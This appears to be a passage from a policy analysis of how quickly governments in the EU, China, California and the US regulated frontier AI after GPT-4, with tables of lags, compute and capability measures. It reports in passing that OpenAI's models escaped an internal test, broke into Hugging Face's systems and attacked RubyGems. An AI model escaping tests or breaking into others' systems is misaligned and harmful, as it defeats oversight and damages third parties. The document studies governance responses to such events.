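Recursive self-improvement means an AI model designing its own successor without human input. Accounts of this last recommendation differ. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, a supporter, said the report included a ban, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). The governor's announcement mentions only the authority to impose a cap, which would let the state decide later whether to impose one and how strict to make it.

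With four outside experts and the state's emergency services office, the agency took only about two months to answer the order's questions and go beyond them. The Commission has been reviewing its compute threshold for much longer without announcing a result, but a recommendation is much easier to produce than a binding rule. The executive order changed no company's duties and, according to its final paragraph, creates no enforceable rights. It passes Liu's test only if a review of existing law with a fixed deadline counts as a formal regulatory review.

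Legislators have to do the rest. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom in January 2027, promised to move quickly on a bill once in office. AVERI, a non-profit that works on independent AI audits, urged Newsom to call a special session or use existing powers instead of waiting. KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026) reported on 2 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the 85-page report. Newsom planned another executive order for the following week so that agencies could start preparing before the bills passed.

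Preparation matters because companies would need approved organisations to carry out any mandatory verification. In September, shortly before the executive order, Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a system for approving independent verification organisations. According to the California Senate, the system is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the executive order, the agency must publish its application procedures and criteria by 1 May 2027. A separate register of AI auditors is due by December 2027. So even if the legislature made verification compulsory in January, companies would probably have no approved organisation to hire before May.

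A bill passed in 2027 would normally not take effect until 1 January 2028, more than 17 months after OpenAI's disclosure. The legislature can make an urgent law take effect immediately, but only with a two-thirds majority.

### Executive action and federal bills

The US government's fastest intervention of 2026 was an export-control action in June that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The administration needed no new law because export-control statutes already let it restrict sensitive technology. Cornelißen uses the episode to warn software developers how quickly a model they depend on can become unavailable.

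The export action had a more immediate effect than any of the rules on frontier models had by then, but its scope was narrow. An export control restricts who can obtain a model, so it would not have stopped OpenAI's models from escaping an internal test. It is also easy to reverse. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September, so the restriction had either ended by then or allowed exceptions.

Comparing the speed of executives with that of legislatures can be unfair to legislatures, because executives can often act quickly only after legislators have taken the time to pass a law. The AI Office could question OpenAI within weeks because the Parliament and the Council had passed the AI Act two years earlier, just as Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT had relied on an existing privacy law. Newsom acted almost as quickly, but he had no comparable power over incidents like the Hugging Face breach and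 could only commission advice.

Congress has not yet given a federal agency standing powers over frontier models comparable to the AI Office's. Mills reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September, 65 days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A year-long violation could cost about $91 million. The EU's maximum fine, 3 percent of annual revenue, would be higher for a company with revenue above roughly $3 billion.

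*The strongest AI bills yet*, published in *Transformer* in December 2026, describes three proposals that would go further. Each would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and hold developers liable for some of the unintentional harm their models cause. Congress had enacted none of the three by 4 December.

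Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after passage. The EU's experience with a 36-person unit suggests that a new regulator needs about that long to hire evaluators and write its procedures. But GPT-5's release and the break-in at Hugging Face were less than 18 months apart. Had Congress passed the draft on 4 December 2026, most of its measures would have begun in June 2028, almost two years after the break-in. The government could shorten that wait by starting with duties that need little preparation, such as incident reporting, and phasing in the evaluators later.

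## The lags compared across laws, model generations and clocks

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, 548 days after GPT-4, so each lag is 548 days shorter when counted from o1-preview. Each cell in the table gives the lag in days from GPT-4, then from o1-preview. A dash means the rule had no such stage or its exact date is unclear.

| Rule | Proposal | Issue or enactment | Application | Enforcement or first use | Status on 4 December 2026 |
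|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, deep synthesis provisions | – | – | −63 / −611 | – | In force |
| China, interim measures on generative AI | 28 / −520 | 121 / −427 | 154 / −394 | 154 / −394, mostly under older statutes | In force |
| US voluntary commitments | – | 129 / −419 | Not binding | – | Voluntary |
| US executive order | – | 230 / −318 | 318 / −230 | 318 / −230 (mandatory survey) | Repealed on day 678 / 130 |
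| California, SB 1047 | 330 / −218 | Never | – | – | Vetoed on day 565 / 17 |
| EU AI Act, rules for models | −692 / −1,240 | 434 / −114 | 872 / 324 | 1,237 / 689 (powers), 1,259 / 711 (first requests) | In force, first fine open at 1,351 / 803 or more |
| US quarterly reporting rule | 547 / −1 | Never | – | – | Abandoned on day 678 / 130 |
| US export framework | – | About 22 / 4 months | – | – | Withdrawn after about 26 / 8 months |
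| EU guidelines on model rules | – | 857 / 309 | Not binding | – | In use |
| California, SB 53 | – | 930 / 382 | 1,024 / 476 | – | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | – | 993 to 1,023 / 445 to 475 | 1,389 / 841, due | – | Enacted, not yet applied |
| US federal statute on frontier models | Several bills | Open at 1,361 / 813 or more | – | – | Open |

Governments issued or signed these binding texts between 121 and about 1,020 days after GPT-4's release. The duties that have begun took effect between 154 and 1,024 days after the release, apart from those in China's earlier provisions on deep synthesis. An average would be of little use because it would combine a content rule written by a few Chinese agencies with a statute that the EU's institutions negotiated for three years. It would also have to leave out the US federal statute, which has the longest lag.

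The lag behind GPT-4 is also a poor measure of how quickly each government worked. The time from proposal to outcome is a better one because it doesn't require a trigger date. The EU took 1,126 days from proposal to enactment, China took 93 days from draft to final text, and California took 235 days from the introduction of SB 1047 to its veto.

The lags from o1-preview are mostly negative, but only because the rules already existed when it was released. None of those rules mentions reasoning models. Two of the first changes after the release removed protections or prevented new ones. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on day 17, and Trump revoked the executive order on day 130. The first texts to include reinforcement learning in the compute count were the Commission's guidelines on day 309 and SB 53 on day 382. No threshold in the table counts the compute a model uses while answering, so the lag to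 such a threshold is more than 800 days and still growing.

The EU's compliance deadline for GPT-4 and o1-preview is later than the table suggests. Both were on the market before August 2025, so OpenAI has until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance, if it still offers them then. That is 1,602 days after GPT-4's release and 1,054 days after o1-preview's.

### Which jurisdiction came first

The order of the jurisdictions depends on what ends the lag. In the next table, the numbers are days from GPT-4.

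| What ends the lag | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal of the main rule now in force | EU (−692) | China (28) | California (after 565) | US federal (no such rule) |
| Binding text, including repealed ones | China (121) | US federal (230) | EU (434) | California (930) |
| Binding text still in force | China (121) | EU (434) | California (930) | US federal (open at 1,361) |
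| Duty in application that concerns dangerous capabilities | US federal (318) | EU (872) | California (1,024) | China (none in the table) |

Whether the EU, China or the US federal government comes first depends on what counts as a response. The EU is first if a proposal is enough, though its 2021 proposal had no chapter on models like GPT-4. China is first if the rule must be binding. The United States is first if the rule must also address dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, because its survey required developers to report their safety tests. However, the United States is last if only rules that have survived count.

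Changing the start date does not affect this order, as long as every jurisdiction has the same one. Counting from September 2022, when GPT-4 probably existed inside OpenAI, adds about 181 days to every lag, and counting from o1-preview subtracts 548. The choice of clock does not affect the order either, since every clock in use moves forward with the calendar. Whether one government was faster than another therefore depends on the end date and on how repealed rules are treated, not on whether the count starts from GPT-4 or ChatGPT.

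### The same lags on other clocks

The relative length of two lags can still depend on the clock used to measure them. The next table converts the main lags since GPT-4's release to different clocks. It gives growth in training compute twice, once based on the largest training run with a public estimate and once based on Epoch AI's trend of 4.6-fold growth per year.

| Step | Days | Generations passed | Growth in largest known run | Growth at 4.6 times a year | Gain on the Capabilities Index |
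|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures apply | 154 | 0 | None | 1.9 times | 0 points |
| US executive order signed | 230 | 0 | None | 2.6 times | 0 points |
| EU AI Act enacted | 434 | 0 | 2.4 times | 6 times | 2.5 points |
| EU model rules apply | 872 | 1 | 24 times | 38 times | 23 points |
| SB 53 applies | 1,024 | 1 or 2 | 24 times | 72 times | 28 points |
| EU enforcement powers begin | 1,237 | 2 | 24 times or more | 176 times | 35 or 36 points |
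| US federal statute, still open | 1,361 or more | 2 or more | 24 times or more | 295 times or more | 40 points or more |

SB 53's lag in model generations is uncertain because no single release marks the start of autonomous agents. By January 2026, developers were already selling agents that could complete software tasks lasting hours, but the break-ins that forced regulators to deal with these agents came later that year.

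The compute trend comes from a May 2025 forecast in which Epoch AI expected it to continue until 2030. The data up to mid-2025 fit it well. The largest known run grew about 4.9 times a year from GPT-4 to Grok-3, and about 3.9 times a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. The public record is not useful after that, because Epoch AI's data on models released up to May 2026 have no compute figures for the leading closed models of 2026. If nobody trained anything larger than Grok 4 before August 2026, the largest run grew only about 2.5 times a year after GPT-4. The EU's enforcement lag therefore corresponds to anywhere from 24 to 176 times more compute.

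Compute has also become a poor guide to which model leads. In the same data, GPT-5 is listed at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about an eighth of Grok 4's compute rather than the fifth used in earlier comparisons. Both figures are speculative, but GPT-5 was still the more capable model, scoring 150 on the Capabilities Index to Grok 4's 147. A clock based on the largest training run would not have moved when GPT-5 came out.

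The Capabilities Index is more informative for these dates. Epoch AI explains that a score means nothing by itself, but differences between scores can be compared because the scale is linear. The gains in the table come from the best score available on each date in Epoch AI's list of models. GPT-4 scored 125.8 at its release, and no listed model had beaten it when China's measures took effect or when Biden signed the executive order. The best score was GPT-4o's 128.3 when the Council approved the AI Act in May 2024, and 148.8, from OpenAI's o3-pro, when the model rules began to apply in August 2025.

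The frontier advanced far more in the second half of the EU's 872-day lag than in the first. It gained 2.5 points on the index in the 434 days from GPT-4's release to enactment, and about 20 points in the 438 days from enactment to application. Epoch AI finds that progress on the index nearly doubled in speed from April 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared. Gringras and Salahshoor give an average growth of about 12.5 points a year between March 2023 and April 2026. At that rate, the frontier would have gained about 15 points in the 434 days before enactment, six times the actual gain in the best scores.

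But the small gain before enactment is uncertain. GPT-4's score has a confidence interval from about 115 to 133, so the true change could have been zero or several times larger. The gain also depends on the exact date used. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, at 132.3, appears in the list three days after the Council's decision, and including it would raise the gain from 2.5 points to 6.5. The gains of 20 points and more are much more certain.

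The figure for August 2026 comes from a later version of the index. ProPakistani, a Pakistani news site, reported in June that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead with 161 points. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship in late July, scored 162 in Epoch AI's September ranking. The minimum for the open federal case uses the top score in that ranking, 166. Epoch AI recalculates all scores as it adds tests, but the effect here is small, with GPT-4 moving only from 125.8 to 126.0 between two versions.

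The choice of clock can also reverse the order of two lags that start from different models. The AI Act's enactment came 434 days after GPT-4, and the Commission's guidelines, which explained how to count reasoning models' training, came 309 days after o1-preview. The guidelines' lag was shorter in days but longer when measured by the gain in the best score, which was about 12 points over those 309 days, five times the gain between GPT-4 and enactment.

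Task length is easier to picture than points on an index. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the non-profit evaluator METR keeps up to date, estimates each AI agent's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the agent has an even chance of completing. METR pays professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, times them, and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. The horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent runs. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

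METR (2026) wrote in January that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, the horizon would double almost six times in the 1,237 days to EU enforcement, growing about 56-fold. The true figure is probably higher, because Epoch AI reports that growth in METR's measure sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. Allowing for that gives about seven doublings, or 130-fold growth. The Capabilities Index gives a similar estimate. When it launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the horizon, so a gain of 36 points would mean about 150-fold growth.

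These are extrapolations, because the test can no longer reliably measure the best agents. In May 2026, when METR published a result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. GPT-5 came out five days after the EU's model rules began to apply, and 16 hours is seven times its horizon. Agents seem to have reached about 16 hours three months before the AI Office could enforce anything.

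Since January 2026, the best models with downloadable weights have been about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. Once a model's weights are published, a regulator can no longer recall every copy. Even the shortest lag from GPT-4 to a binding rule that responded to it, China's 154 days, is longer than four months. At the pace of 2026, a government that starts drafting a rule when a new ability appears will usually finish after the ability is freely available. The AI Act avoids part of this problem because it also covers new models in the class it regulates.

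### When rules delay the models

All the lags so far start from a model's first release anywhere. Starting from its release in each jurisdiction seems fairer, since consumers face little risk from a chatbot they cannot use, but a jurisdiction's rules can delay that release.

GovAI measured this effect by comparing 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of these releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. The study reports 68 such cases and appears to count the EU and the UK separately, since the two shares amount to roughly 41 and 26 releases. Using public sources, GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

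Most of the regulatory delays came from data protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced more obstacles than text-only models. The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws, so the study attributes the EU's higher share to stricter enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delays. Figueiredo (2026), writing for MLex, notes the researchers' warning that enforcement of the Act could still create barriers. Their data end before enforcement began.

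The attributions deserve some caution because public sources include companies' own explanations, and a company has reasons to blame a regulator rather than an unfinished product. The difference between the EU and the UK is harder to blame on an unfinished product, because the same companies were releasing the same models in both markets.

These delays make strict regulators look quick when the lag is counted from local release. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in the United States on 4 March 2024 but did not open its web app to Europeans until 71 days later. The EU Council approved the AI Act 78 days after the American release and 7 days after the European one. Ernie Bot in China is a more extreme case, because the regulator controlled the launch, and counting from local release changes the lag from 152 days to −16.

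A model that is never released in a jurisdiction has no local release date, so counting from local release leaves out the models most affected by the rules. A dataset should therefore start from the first release anywhere and record the local delay in a separate column. This overstates local consumers' exposure to models they could not use, but it is the right choice for dangers that cross borders. OpenAI's models, for example, broke into other companies' systems without needing a European release.

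For the most capable models, the bias has been small. According to GovAI, the top-ranked model on the Capabilities Index never reached the UK late, and Claude 3 Opus was the only one to reach the EU late. Even then, EU developers could use it through Anthropic's API on the same day as Americans. The bias would matter more in a study of Meta's models or of image and video tools.

The study also shows that measuring the lag to the first AI law can miss earlier rules that affect AI. The EU's data protection law affected the release of models more visibly than the AI Act did. In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026), John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, says policymakers should consider delays to access when they design AI rules. A delay may be worthwhile if a company uses it to fix a real privacy problem. The study counts the delays but does not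 measure what people gained or lost from them.

### What other studies of lag measured

Many accounts take it for granted that governance lags behind AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts models that improve significantly from month to month with major laws that typically take years. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed experts on European AI policy, and most respondents expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next decade. One objected that the old argument that regulation lags behind innovation was "not universally true". China's provisions on deep synthesis, which took effect 63 days before GPT-4's release, support the objection, at least on speed. The survey recorded expectations, so it cannot show how large any lag has been.

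Liu comes closer to a method by dividing the lag into three parts. The *observational* lag is the time until authorities can reliably see a change, the *institutional* lag is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response, and the *distributive* lag is the time until help reaches the affected workers or regions. Liu pairs these delays with measures of coverage, such as the share of deployments that companies must report. A government that responds quickly to everything it can see may still have a serious lag if it sees only a small part of the field.

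Liu wrote about robots and the labour market, but the division also helps with the incidents of 2026. The public learned about the May attack on RubyGems at least 103 days after it happened. The AI Office questioned OpenAI between 34 and 85 days after the company disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Although the incidents differ, they suggest that finding out can take longer than responding. If so, faster incident reporting would shorten the total lag more than faster legislation would.

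Liu has not applied the indicators to real data. The paper suggests, for example, that a review might start when a warehouse's robot operating hours rise by more than 20 percent in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fall by more than 10 percent, but it describes these numbers as untested illustrations.

In a footnote to their study of US federal documents, Hung and colleagues give three examples of enacted measures, which took 435, 445 and 664 days to get from proposal to enactment. The shortest delay was for a measure on computer systems used against human trafficking. They did not calculate a typical delay for their 684 documents, so quoting "435 to 664 days" as the speed of US AI legislation would be a mistake. They also counted a narrow provision and a major executive order equally, and their source leaves out most general laws that apply to AI.

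Their figures on coverage are more useful. Of the 684 documents, 123 mentioned AI with dangerous capabilities, and 40 of those described measures against it in detail. Only nine mentioned risks from several AI agents interacting, one of them in detail. The collection ended in January 2026, a few months before agents from OpenAI attacked RubyGems. Federal officials and legislators had thus written a great deal about AI but little about the kind of system involved in that attack.

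Failure First considers its self-published index of ten events too small for statistical conclusions and warns that a negative lag does not indicate effective protection.

The cases in this section's main table are also too few for statistics, and they are not independent. California, New York and the Biden administration all used the 10^26 FLOP threshold, and *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead author is Scott Singer, says that SB 53 inspired the laws in New York and Illinois. Treating the three state laws as separate evidence of how fast states respond would count much the same decision three times.

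### Acting early and acting late

A long lag is a failure only if an earlier rule would have been better. *Trust but Verify* describes the problem of when to act as an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that a premature response may entrench ineffective policies, but waiting for evidence may leave society exposed to serious risks.

The history of the AI Act supports the warning about acting early. If the EU had passed the 2021 proposal unchanged, it would have had a law before GPT-4 that required almost nothing of the model's developer. The long negotiation gave legislators time to add a chapter on models, so part of the lag improved the law. The compute thresholds also support the warning, because officials chose them before anyone had released a reasoning model, and the EU threshold was still at its original value 33 months later.

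The case against waiting has grown stronger since 2024. Newsom asked for rules based on evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, and less than two years later models were breaking into other companies' systems. *Trust but Verify* says that once-hypothetical risks are now documented. The effects of delay can also be hard to reverse, because companies build products and habits around the absence of rules, and the models whose weights they publish in the meantime stay in circulation.

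Both arguments depend on how easily a government can correct a rule. An early mistake does little harm if officials can fix it within months, but a great deal if the fix needs another three-year negotiation. It would therefore help to measure a second lag, from when a flaw becomes known to when it is corrected. For the EU threshold, the flaw was clear by January 2025 at the latest, when DeepSeek released R1. The Commission has had the power to change the threshold without a new law but has not done so. The slow part was the decision, which suggests that a power to revise also needs a deadline.

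*Trust but Verify* presents SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma. The law lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the claims. Legislators can write stricter rules once they know more. This is a sensible design for a field in which the companies hold most of the expertise, and it imposes little burden if the feared dangers never appear.

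A law meant to produce evidence works only if it collects the right evidence, and SB 53 did not require a report on the Hugging Face breach, one of the most informative events of the law's first year. The public found out because Hugging Face and OpenAI spoke about it. *Trust but Verify* lists better reporting of serious incidents among the things California still needs. Lower reporting thresholds would be easy to justify as an early rule, since a report restricts nobody's research and officials can ignore trivial ones.

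### Speed, coverage and effect

A lag shows the order of two events, and that a rule could not have bound anyone before it applied. For example, the AI Office could not have fined OpenAI for a breach of the model rules in 2025. But the order alone does not show that the first event caused the second. The EU's enforcement powers began 12 days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, on a date legislators had fixed two years earlier.

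A short lag also does not prove that a rule covers the problem. California's SB 53 had been in force for 201 days when the breach became public, but it did not cover the breach. The EU's model rules had applied for 353 days, though lawyers dispute whether they cover models that escape during testing. So that readers don't mistake an early law for one that anticipated the problem, a dataset could record coverage in a separate column as "yes", "no" or "disputed" and cite the provision that supports the answer. The entry for SB 53 would then show a lag of −201 days and "no" for coverage.

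Even a rule that applies and covers the right models may not change what companies do. The AI Act has required developers to publish a summary of their training data since August 2025. Enforcement began a year later, and five days after that, the Irish research group AIAL reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that it had found 39 summaries and thought about 20 more were missing. The group had already excluded the older models that have until 2027 to comply. By this count, about a third of the required summaries were missing a year after the duty began. The 872-day lag to application is correct, but it only measures the time until the duty began, and the developers of the models without summaries had still not fulfilled it.

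AIAL reported that more summaries had appeared as the enforcement date approached, which suggests that the prospect of fines had some influence. If so, day 1,237 is a better end date than day 872 for studying companies' behaviour. But a company can comply with the rule by publishing a summary without reducing harm. To measure harm, researchers would need to know how many serious incidents occurred before and after the rules took effect, and in late November 2026 the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many there had been.
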